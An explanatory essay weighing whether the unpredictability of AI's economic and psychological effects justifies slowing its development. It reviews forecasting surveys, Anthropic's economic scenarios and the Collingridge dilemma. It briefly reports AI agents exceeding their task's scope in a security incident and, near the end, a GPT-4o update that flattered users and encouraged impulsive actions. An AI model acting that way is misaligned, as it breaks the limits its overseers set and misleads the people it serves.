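# Whether unpredictable effects of a powerful technology justify precautionary restraint on its development

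## The argument from unpredictability and the terms it uses

Since 2023, researchers, executives and campaigners have called for limits on how fast companies build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or outdo people across a wide range of intellectual work. Many of them point to a particular danger, such as terrorists using AI to design a weapon or AI systems escaping human control. Some give a different reason. Nobody can tell, they say, what the technology will do to economies or to the way people think and feel, and a society should not rush blind into a change of that size. This is the argument from unpredictability. In steps, it runs:

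1. Advanced AI will have very large effects on society.
2. Nobody can forecast its economic and psychological effects.
3. Some of those effects may be bad and hard to undo.
4. Therefore governments and developers should slow or pause its development.

Step 3 requires only that bad and lasting effects are possible, which hardly anyone would deny of so general a technology. No step predicts that they will happen. Lasting effects matter because of irreversibility. An action is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or can undo it only with great difficulty. Some actions in AI are already irreversible. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) cannot recall them.

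Someone can consistently claim that a technology's effects will be very large and that nobody can forecast them, because the size of an effect is sometimes foreseeable when its direction is not. A person who emigrates, for example, can be sure that the move will change her life and have little idea how. Still, "very large" is a kind of forecast, and a defender of the argument needs to give some evidence for it.

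The bigger gap comes just before the conclusion. A reader could accept the first three steps and still go ahead, because some of the unforeseeable effects may be good. The argument needs a rule under which unpredictability justifies restraint, meaning any deliberate limit on building or releasing a technology, from a short delay to a ban. People who make the argument often leave this rule unstated. Environmental law has a family of such rules, known as the precautionary principle, which permit or require protective action before science has established a harm.

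### How it differs from an argument about a named harm

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a more familiar case for slower development. He argues that AI systems are taking over the work of building their successors before any lab can reliably align them (make them try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitor them, and he cites a security incident in which AI agents went beyond the scope of their task. Other calls for outside restraint that month had a similar basis. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI leaders as having to choose between falling behind and losing control.

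Both arguments can lead to the same request, but different discoveries would defeat them. If researchers solved alignment and monitoring, Pachocki's main reason for slowing down would disappear. The argument from unpredictability would still apply, because an obedient and well-monitored system could put most of a profession out of work or change how children learn to get along with other people. A trustworthy forecast of mild economic and psychological effects would defeat the argument from unpredictability but would not address the worry about control.

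They also differ over when restraint should end. A pause is a halt to training AI systems above some level of capability, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Researchers can work on alignment during a pause, but if the condition is that people understand what AI does to societies, it is much less clear how they would learn this while the systems in question do not exist.

### Three ways of not knowing

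"We cannot tell" can describe different situations. In the mildest, which decision theorists call risk, people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Someone who bets on a fair die, for example, knows that each of the six faces has a one-in-six chance.

Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. A child faces this kind of uncertainty when she takes a sweet from a bag of red and green ones without knowing how many there are of each.

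Ignorance is a more extreme form of unpredictability, in which nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. For example, a couple who buy an old house may budget for the roof and the wiring, then find a disused well under the kitchen floor.

A person can be in more than one of these positions about the same technology. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress between now and 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically, but they give no odds for any of these in their summary. They also report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others expect lower employment and wages. Both cases are close to Knightian uncertainty. Ignorance covers any possibilities missing from these lists.

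The argument from unpredictability does not apply under risk, when the odds are known. Someone who knows the odds can weigh losses against gains and may well decide to hold back, but the reason is then the size and likelihood of the losses. The argument applies only under Knightian uncertainty or ignorance. The difference between these two matters because under Knightian uncertainty people know the possible outcomes and can at least prepare for each one.

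Unpredictability also comes in degrees. Forecasters measure it by skill, which is how much better a forecast does than a simple baseline, such as assuming that the past trend continues. A common formula is:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who knows no meteorology can forecast a 30 percent chance of rain every morning. The average squared error of this baseline forecast is 0.21 (0.09 on each dry day and 0.49 on each wet one). Skill is the fraction by which a forecaster reduces that error, so a forecaster with an error of 0.14 has a skill of one third. A forecaster who matches the baseline has zero skill, and one who does worse has negative skill.

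A forecast has skill only if it is more accurate than a simple baseline. A prediction that next year's unemployment rate will equal this year's may be close, but it has no skill if the baseline is "no change". The premise that nobody can forecast AI's effects is therefore best read as a claim that no method can forecast the effects that matter better than a simple baseline does, far enough ahead for anyone to act. Researchers can check this claim for effects that have already been measured.

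Few forecasts of more distant effects can be checked yet. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list published by the research group AI Impacts in August 2024, includes an appeal to expert opinion. It reports that the median AI researcher, forecaster or specialist in AI risk often gives human extinction or a similar disempowerment a chance of between 0.4 and 5 percent. It also objects that most of these groups have never demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none, to AI Impacts' knowledge, has demonstrated it for speculative events more than five years away. The objection is to forecasts of a specific harm, but a defender of the argument from unpredictability can cite the same lack of demonstrated skill as support. That support is weak, because a group that has never demonstrated skill may still have some, and nobody can yet score a forecast about 2035.

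### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, gave the classic account of why unpredictability makes a technology hard to control. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. The critic Evgeny Morozov, writing for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes a short version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

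*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) discusses Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed or driven, but they could not have anticipated air pollution, lead in petrol or the depletion of a non-renewable fuel. Those effects are now well known, but other technologies have developed around the car, and changing it means changing them too. The engineers of 1908 understood the car itself well but did not foresee the effects of its use by whole populations.

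Collingridge's view fits awkwardly with the case for a pause. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes a passage from his book in which early ignorance is an obstacle to control, because people know too little about a technology's harmful consequences "to warrant controlling its development". The argument from unpredictability treats that same ignorance as a reason for control.

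His own remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they correct it. Genus and Stirling stress his related advice to keep several technical options open so that nobody depends on any one of them. A system of many small units makes it easier to change course than a few huge plants with specialised infrastructure.

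Croy thinks that this remedy still depends on prediction. Flexibility costs money, and how much of it to buy depends on how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. Knowing only that unforeseen mistakes will happen does not justify the expense either, because they may be trivial. Croy argues that complete ignorance gives a developer no reason to prefer one path to another, so the developer might as well pick at random. With a little knowledge, it makes sense to try a variety of paths, including some that can be corrected later. The case for slow development becomes strong only when experience lets people predict a danger with some reliability.

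The objection applies equally to a pause. A pause has drawbacks, and someone who knows nothing about AI's effects cannot say that it would do more good than harm. A defender of the argument therefore needs a more modest premise than that nobody knows what the effects will be. People must know too little to rule out large and lasting harm, but enough to judge that the harm a delay might prevent outweighs its drawbacks. Such partial knowledge is possible. Croy thinks people have it about many technologies, and remarks that in 1990 people could foresee the effects of an electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car.

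### The 2023 pause letter and its signatories

People do argue this way, though seldom from unpredictability alone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) centres on the condition that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. It adds that this confidence must be well justified and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects.

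This supplies the rule that the four steps lack. The burden of proof falls on the developer and gets heavier as the stakes rise, so a developer who cannot tell whether the effects will be good fails to meet it, even if nobody has identified a harm. The rule is very demanding, and the car of 1908 would not have satisfied it.

The drafters also named harms. They asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and put control of civilisation at risk. When they wrote that no one can "understand, predict, or reliably control" the newest systems, they were describing how the systems behave, not how they will affect a labour market. Looking inside a model would not reveal how many translators will have work in ten years. AI Impacts lists the opacity of AI as a separate argument: developers do not understand the mechanisms inside their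 systems, and powerful systems that nobody understands may misfire on a large scale. One reply on the same list is that people have long used and improved biological products without understanding how they work.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, asked signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people: the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. They acknowledge a very small sample and heavy selection bias, since they approached only people who had signed and heard only from those who chose to answer. A study like this can show that a line of thought exists, but not how common it is, even among the letter's supporters.

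A large majority of those who answered did not envision the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". But the respondents shared an objection to the speed of development.

Two of the interviewees accepted the argument's premise but drew different implications from it. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT, said that consequences are very hard to anticipate. He said this partly in fairness to developers who move fast, since if nobody can foresee the problems, building something and watching what happens can be the quickest way to find and solve them. Benjamin Rosman, a roboticist at the University of the Witwatersrand, accepted that software normally improves this way, but he worried that with AI there may come a time when "you only have one shot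 at getting something right". Both men doubted that the present speed was wise. But the developers they criticise also accept that consequences are hard to foresee, and this becomes a reason for caution only when combined with Rosman's further claim that some mistakes may be irreversible.

Most of the other reasons that Struckman and Kupiec collected were specific harms. Job losses came up in most conversations, and several people mentioned misinformation, users growing attached to chatbots, and power concentrating in a few companies. The closest argument to a pure argument from unpredictability came from an anonymous signatory who would not give up the benefits of industry or the internet, but thought it would have been better to understand and address their side effects as they spread. That argument supports going more slowly and paying attention, which is well short of a ban.

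### More recent versions

The "large impacts" argument on AI Impacts' list has two steps: AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The compilers object that "AI" is a bundle of many technologies, and big bundles always have big impacts. They also note that continuing to produce electricity has an enormous impact compared with stopping, yet nobody regards power companies as a threat to human survival for that reason. They add that the same logic might rule out ever leaving the house, since small acts can also have vast consequences through long chains of cause and effect.

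AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), an older and fuller version of the argument, concludes instead that advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The page quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who started in 2019 from great uncertainty about how artificial general intelligence would develop and concluded that investigating how to direct its impact could prove very valuable. That is far from a call to slow its development. Ngo also credits Ben Garfinkel with the point that even this conclusion requires feasible ways to influence the long-term effects, which may not have existed for the industrial revolution.

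Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments the evidence dilemma. AI's capabilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, with a different emphasis. Collingridge warned that change becomes expensive when governments act late, and Bengio and colleagues add that people may be harmed during the delay. He also thought early knowledge too thin to justify control, to which they add that early control can itself be a mistake. The evidence dilemma does not favour restraint over going ahead, and Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy.

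By 2026 people inside the leading companies were talking in similar terms. Pachocki wrote in September of his concern that "no one is prepared for the consequences" if AI systems keep getting smarter at the present rate. Two months earlier the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that, as Axios' *First look* (2026) put it, the world is ready when it comes. Being unprepared is not quite the same as being unable to predict, so rebutting one complaint would not rebut the other. A town can be unprepared for a flood that forecasters have predicted to the hour, and more time would still help it. Unpredictability does make preparation harder, which may be why the two complaints often appear together.

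In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a milder request, entitled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without halting it. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that ever become necessary. They included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Fortune (2026). People can sign such a request without agreeing on what would make a slowdown necessary.

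Critics can attack the argument from unpredictability at its premise, its inference or its remedy. The premise is that nobody can forecast AI's economic and psychological effects, and the natural way to attack it is to produce forecasts that beat a baseline. The inference is that we should hold back because we cannot predict these effects. It depends on a rule like the one in the pause letter, and that rule needs a defence because nobody can fully foresee the effects of delay either. The remedy is to slow or pause development. Someone could accept the premise and the inference and still believe that a pause would teach people very little, or that they should put their effort into repairing harms as they appear.

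## How well AI's economic effects can be forecast

Published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Other economists have built models in which AI takes over both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) places Acemoglu at the sceptical end of the literature and these models at the optimistic end.

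Much of the gap comes from a few inputs. Acemoglu multiplied four numbers: the share of tasks that AI could affect (about 20 percent), the fraction of those tasks worth automating within ten years (about 23 percent), the average saving in labour costs (about 27 percent) and labour's share of total costs (a little over half). The product is roughly 0.7 percent over a decade. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same 20 percent of tasks and a similar labour share, but it does not exclude tasks that are not worth automating. It also puts the productivity gain per task at 175 percent, a projection from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management work. Its result is 20 percent over a decade, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's.

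Both estimates are open to doubt. The larger one assumes that the gains seen so far from bigger models will continue for ten years, and that the mix of tasks in the economy will stay the same while productivity on many of them nearly triples. Acemoglu's estimate reflects the AI of 2023 and early 2024, which could do far less than today's, so it is now most useful as a historical low end.

### How the Anthropic model turns assumptions into forecasts

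In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a model that makes such disagreements easier to compare. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) treat the economy as a collection of tasks and work out what would happen in the United States by the start of 2030 if AI took on a given share of them. The steps below use numbers from their middle scenario, "substantial".

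1. Work done with AI. AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's tasks, and people use it on 40 percent of the occasions when those tasks come up. AI therefore has a part in 12 percent of all work (0.30 × 0.40).
2. Productivity. On that work AI raises productivity by about 57 percent, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale of the model. Labour receives 60 percent of national income, so TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3 percent.
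3. Output. In three quarters of these cases AI does the task outright, and in the rest it assists a worker. Firms invest in more machines and software to do the automated work, and GDP ends up 8.3 percent above its path without AI.
4. Income. If the economy can add capital easily, workers collect most of the gain in productivity as higher wages. If capital is slow to arrive, its owners earn higher returns and wages rise less. Labour's share of income falls to 56 percent.
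5. Jobs. AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62 percent of workers. Demand for these workers falls. Their wages adjust slowly, so firms lay some of them off, and many then have to look for work in unfamiliar occupations. The longer the search takes, the higher unemployment goes.

In the model, AI also speeds up research. By 2030 this speedup adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work that AI cannot do.

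The three scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how disruptive that use is for workers:

| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects, 2030 | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of occasions on which people use it | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that automates the task | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
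| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment, which would be hard to notice. The extreme scenario has no precedent. Annual unemployment in the United States peaked slightly below 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, and at the scenario's growth rate of 15.4 percent a year, the economy would double in under five years.

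Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and write that nobody can yet rule out any of them. All three start from measurements for mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14 percent of tasks and people used it for those tasks roughly 10 percent of the time, so it had a part in less than 2 percent of all work. The figures for 2030 are assumptions. The scenarios hardly differ until after 2027 because they share a starting point, so their early agreement is not evidence that the next year is predictable.

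The paper tests how its results change when the AI stays the same but other assumptions vary. It assumes that cognitive wages close half the gap to their new level each year, but economists have no agreed figure for this. If wages adjust at once, unemployment in the extreme scenario is 3.1 percent, and cognitive wages are 42 percent lower than they would be without AI. If wages adjust very slowly, unemployment reaches 15.2 percent and cognitive wages end up slightly higher. GDP changes much less, from 37 percent above the no-AI path to 29 percent. The supply of capital matters as much for pay. Under different assumptions about it, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up anywhere from 9 percent lower to 30 percent higher. So even someone who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030, and how widely people would use it, could not say whether it would raise or lower the average wage.

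The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises, catastrophic risks, and robots that could take over physical work. It omits the further layoffs that could follow when workers who lose their jobs cut their spending. In the model, better research does not improve AI itself, which rules out runaway growth. Workers differ only in whether they have a job and which of two broad groups of occupations they belong to, so the model gives little information about individual losses. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political obstacles to these omissions, including opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development.

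Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that outside economists who read a draft disagreed about whether the model overstates or understates AI's effects. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

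### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

Forecasters may expect different economic effects because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Even if they agree on that, they may disagree about how a given level of capability would affect the economy. The Anthropic scenarios vary both at once, so they cannot show which disagreement is larger.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of the American economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about geopolitics. Respondents took about eight hours on average. They first forecast what they expected to happen, then what they would expect under each of three assumptions about AI in 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle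 half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that would take that person five days. Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

On average the economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 percent, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Their median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5 percent a year, close to the recent average, and it rose only to 3.3 percent if progress was rapid. They expected unemployment of 5 percent in 2030, or 6 percent with rapid progress. They most often explained these small effects by arguing that new technologies take a long time to spread through an economy. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

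These forecasts are far below Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which GDP grows by almost 7 percent a year on average between 2024 and 2030. Even with rapid progress, the typical economist in the survey saw only a one-in-ten chance of growth above 5.5 percent a year in 2025–2029, and the typical AI expert saw the same chance of growth above 6.5 percent. The forecasts are lower even though the survey's rapid-progress scenario includes capable robots and Anthropic's model has none, so part of the difference must come from economic assumptions, including how quickly firms adopt the available technology.

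Karger and colleagues also measured the two kinds of disagreement directly. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's growth forecasts for 2030 and divided the total variance (a measure of spread) into parts. About 84 percent came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. The rest came from disagreement between economists, with 16.1 percent of the total due to differences over what AI of a given capability would do to growth and 0.3 percent due to differences over how capable AI would be. For labour force participation in 2050 (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), these two kinds of disagreement accounted for 39.7 and 0.2 percent.

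The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that published estimates vary largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most of what people can), while most economists do not.

These findings can be reconciled because they concern different groups of people. People who publish growth models choose very different assumptions about AI, so their results differ. The survey's decomposition covers economists, who mostly gave rapid progress a low probability and expected it to change growth by only about one percentage point. If forecasters think capability matters little for growth, even strong disagreement about capability adds little to the spread of their growth forecasts.

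The decomposition exaggerates the contrast because it treats slow and moderate progress as a single case, and so counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Economists disagreed widely about the chance of slow progress, with a quarter of them putting it at 17 percent or less and another quarter at 60 percent or more. The correction would probably be small, since the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points. Respondents may also have pictured different kinds of AI under the same description. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, although reweighting the economists by experience and region made little difference to the main results.

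Among economists, at least, the disagreement is mainly about economics, so better forecasts of AI's capabilities would not remove most of it. A separate panel of experts surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than the main survey's respondents did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Most of these forecasts cannot be checked before 2030, so their credibility depends partly on how accurate similar forecasts have been. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder published an estimate that roughly a quarter of American jobs could move abroad, though this was not a prediction of how many would. In a 2026 labour market study for Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory noted that most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

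People have also often misread the best-known estimate of automation as a forecast of job losses. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They had machine learning researchers judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. Frey and Osborne did not predict that 47 percent of workers would lose their jobs, and nothing close to that has happened. The estimate also depended heavily on the method. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks of individual workers instead of whole occupations, and found that only about 9 percent of jobs were highly automatable.

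The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes predictions for each occupation, so it offers a fairer test. Massenkoff and McCrory report that its predictions have usually got the direction of change right but have been hardly more accurate than extending past trends in a straight line.

Economic forecasts can be hard to score even in hindsight, because experts sometimes disagree about what happened. Studies of industrial robots reach opposite conclusions about their effect on employment, and economists still debate how many jobs the United States lost to trade with China.

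METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested a much narrower prediction in 2025, and forecasters got even the direction of the effect wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues studied 16 experienced programmers working on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. They randomly decided, task by task, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, while economists predicted 39 percent and machine learning experts 38 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Afterward, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

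The trial was small, and the range of plausible slowdowns ran from 2 to 39 percent. Its result also became dated quickly. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that programmers from the original trial were 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits 4 percent faster, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted its help with, so the true gain was probably larger.

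The original trial matters for forecasting mainly because the people closest to the technology misjudged an effect it was already having on them. Estimates of gains per task, a main input to the Anthropic model, also still differ widely. Korinek and colleagues start from values of 0.30 to 0.45 on their logarithmic scale, based on field trials and data from leading firms, while an estimate based on conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude is 1.6. On an ordinary scale, the estimates range from work going about 1.4 times as fast to five times as fast.

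### What the data of 2026 show

So far AI has had no clear effect on overall employment in the United States. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. The forecast was off by less than 0.1 percent of the labour force, but it got the direction of change wrong.

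Unemployment can also stay low when hiring is weak. Carbonaro quotes a bank economist who points out that with an ageing workforce and less immigration, the country needs fewer new jobs to keep people employed. Average hourly pay rose 3.0 percent over the year, less than inflation.

In July 2026 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market. His evidence, described by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, was that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. He did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar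 jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. The data do not support the early end of that timeframe, which runs until 2030.

McCrory's finding does not rule out smaller effects. The earlier study with Massenkoff could detect a difference between the unemployment rates of exposed and unexposed workers only if it was about one percentage point or larger. It also found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in the most exposed occupations, though this result was barely statistically significant. Young people who cannot find a first job may go back to school or stop looking, in which case they do not count as unemployed.

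Later evidence is mixed. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among young workers. These workers took longer to find new jobs but didn't lose their jobs any faster. This seems to conflict with McCrory's finding, possibly because he classified jobs by the tasks people actually use AI for, while Kaymak classified them by the tasks AI can do. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

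Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied recent graduates, whom many people expected AI to hurt first. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that graduates entering work in 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates that summer, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result did not change when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

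Even where young workers are doing worse, AI may not be the reason. Karger and colleagues cite Danish research that found a similar decline in early-career employment, but no strong link between that decline and whether a worker's firm had adopted generative AI.

Labour's share of income reached a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios. Korinek and colleagues use a conventional starting value of 60 percent, so the official figure does not mean that the economy has passed their "substantial" scenario. The share has also been falling since about 1980, long before modern AI. Productivity had not clearly accelerated by the end of 2025. Over the preceding five years, output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year and total factor productivity by about 1 percent, the rate Korinek and colleagues assume for an economy without AI.

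None of this shows which scenario is under way. Korinek and colleagues point out that small effects so far could mean that AI's impact will stay small or that a much larger change has just begun. Since AI was involved in less than 2 percent of work in mid-2026, even the extreme scenario would look unremarkable at this stage.

### What can be forecast, and how far ahead

A forecast that national unemployment will change little over the next year has a good chance of being close, but it would probably be no more accurate than simply assuming the rate will stay the same. Monthly job growth is harder to predict, as November's figures showed.

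Forecasters agree more about the direction of AI's economic effects by 2030 than about their size. Most expect AI to raise output and reduce labour's share of income, and every group surveyed expected faster AI progress to mean that fewer adults work or look for work. Estimates of how much GDP will rise are much less reliable, and those for unemployment and wages are less reliable still, because they also depend on how quickly pay adjusts and how easily people change occupation. It is also unclear which occupations will shrink. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between economists' predictions for 43 occupational groups and a standard measure of exposure to AI.

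The range of forecasts becomes very wide by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives the economists' 80 percent interval for labour force participation in 2050 after rapid AI progress as 45.5 to 61 percent. The difference is about one adult in six.

The claim that AI's economic effects are unpredictable is therefore too strong. People can say something about the coming year and the likely direction of the effects, but nobody has shown skill at forecasting their size, or who will bear them, several years ahead. Those longer-range questions are close to Knightian uncertainty, in which outcomes can't be given reliable probabilities. Forecasters can still assign probabilities to scenarios, as economists did when they gave rapid progress 14 percent, but such estimates have no track record.

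Some of this uncertainty may shrink before the largest effects arrive. Korinek and colleagues think AI's economic path could become clearer within a year or two, because researchers can measure how many tasks AI can do, how many firms use it, how much time it saves and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. A recession or another shock could make these measurements harder to interpret.

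## How well AI's psychological effects can be forecast

Hardly anyone has published numerical forecasts of how AI will affect loneliness, relationships or mental health, so there is little direct evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. The closest evidence comes from two tournaments in which social scientists forecast changes in Americans' well-being and attitudes.

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran two forecasting tournaments during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Every team received the same monthly data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next twelve months. In November, 120 teams, some of them new, used six more months of data to forecast the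 remaining six months. The organisers compared the May forecasts with those of 802 members of the public, and both rounds with three simple baselines: the average of past values, a random walk (the latest value plus a random change) and a straight line through past data.

In May the scientists beat all three baselines on only one of the 12 measures, people's openly stated bias about gender and careers, with a forecast skill of a little over a third. In November they beat all three on five measures, all of them about racial or gender bias. On political polarisation the straight-line forecast had about half their error, so their skill was roughly −1. Overall they were no more accurate than the public, and life satisfaction was the only measure with substantial evidence that they did better. More confident teams were not more accurate.

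Expertise helped a little. Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the topic, if they used past data, and if they kept their statistical models simple.

The pandemic made forecasting harder, but it also made the test more relevant to the argument from unpredictability, which is about a large disturbance too. Forecasters might do better in calmer times. Many of the measures shifted sharply when the pandemic began and then started to return to their old levels, which is why the May forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the last six. If AI changes people's habits permanently, forecasts based on past data will not become more accurate in this way. A parallel project, reported by PsyPost (2023), also found shortcomings in psychological scientists' predictions of societal change.

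### Two surprises at OpenAI

A company that builds a chatbot knows far more about it than an outside psychologist, and can test it on users before release. OpenAI ran such tests in April 2025 on an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, but the update it released still flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company calls this behaviour sycophancy.

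OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. During training, the company scores a model's answers in several ways and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used its memory of a user and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

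The update then did well on most of the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the positive results and released it. Three days after the release, the company began to withdraw the update. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, quotes its first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because people tend to enjoy being flattered.

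This effect was at least partly foreseeable. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not built a test for it into the release process. The episode is better evidence that a product can pass every available test and still have a bad effect than that such effects can't be foreseen. OpenAI also admitted it was surprised that far more users were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, a use the company had not made a priority.

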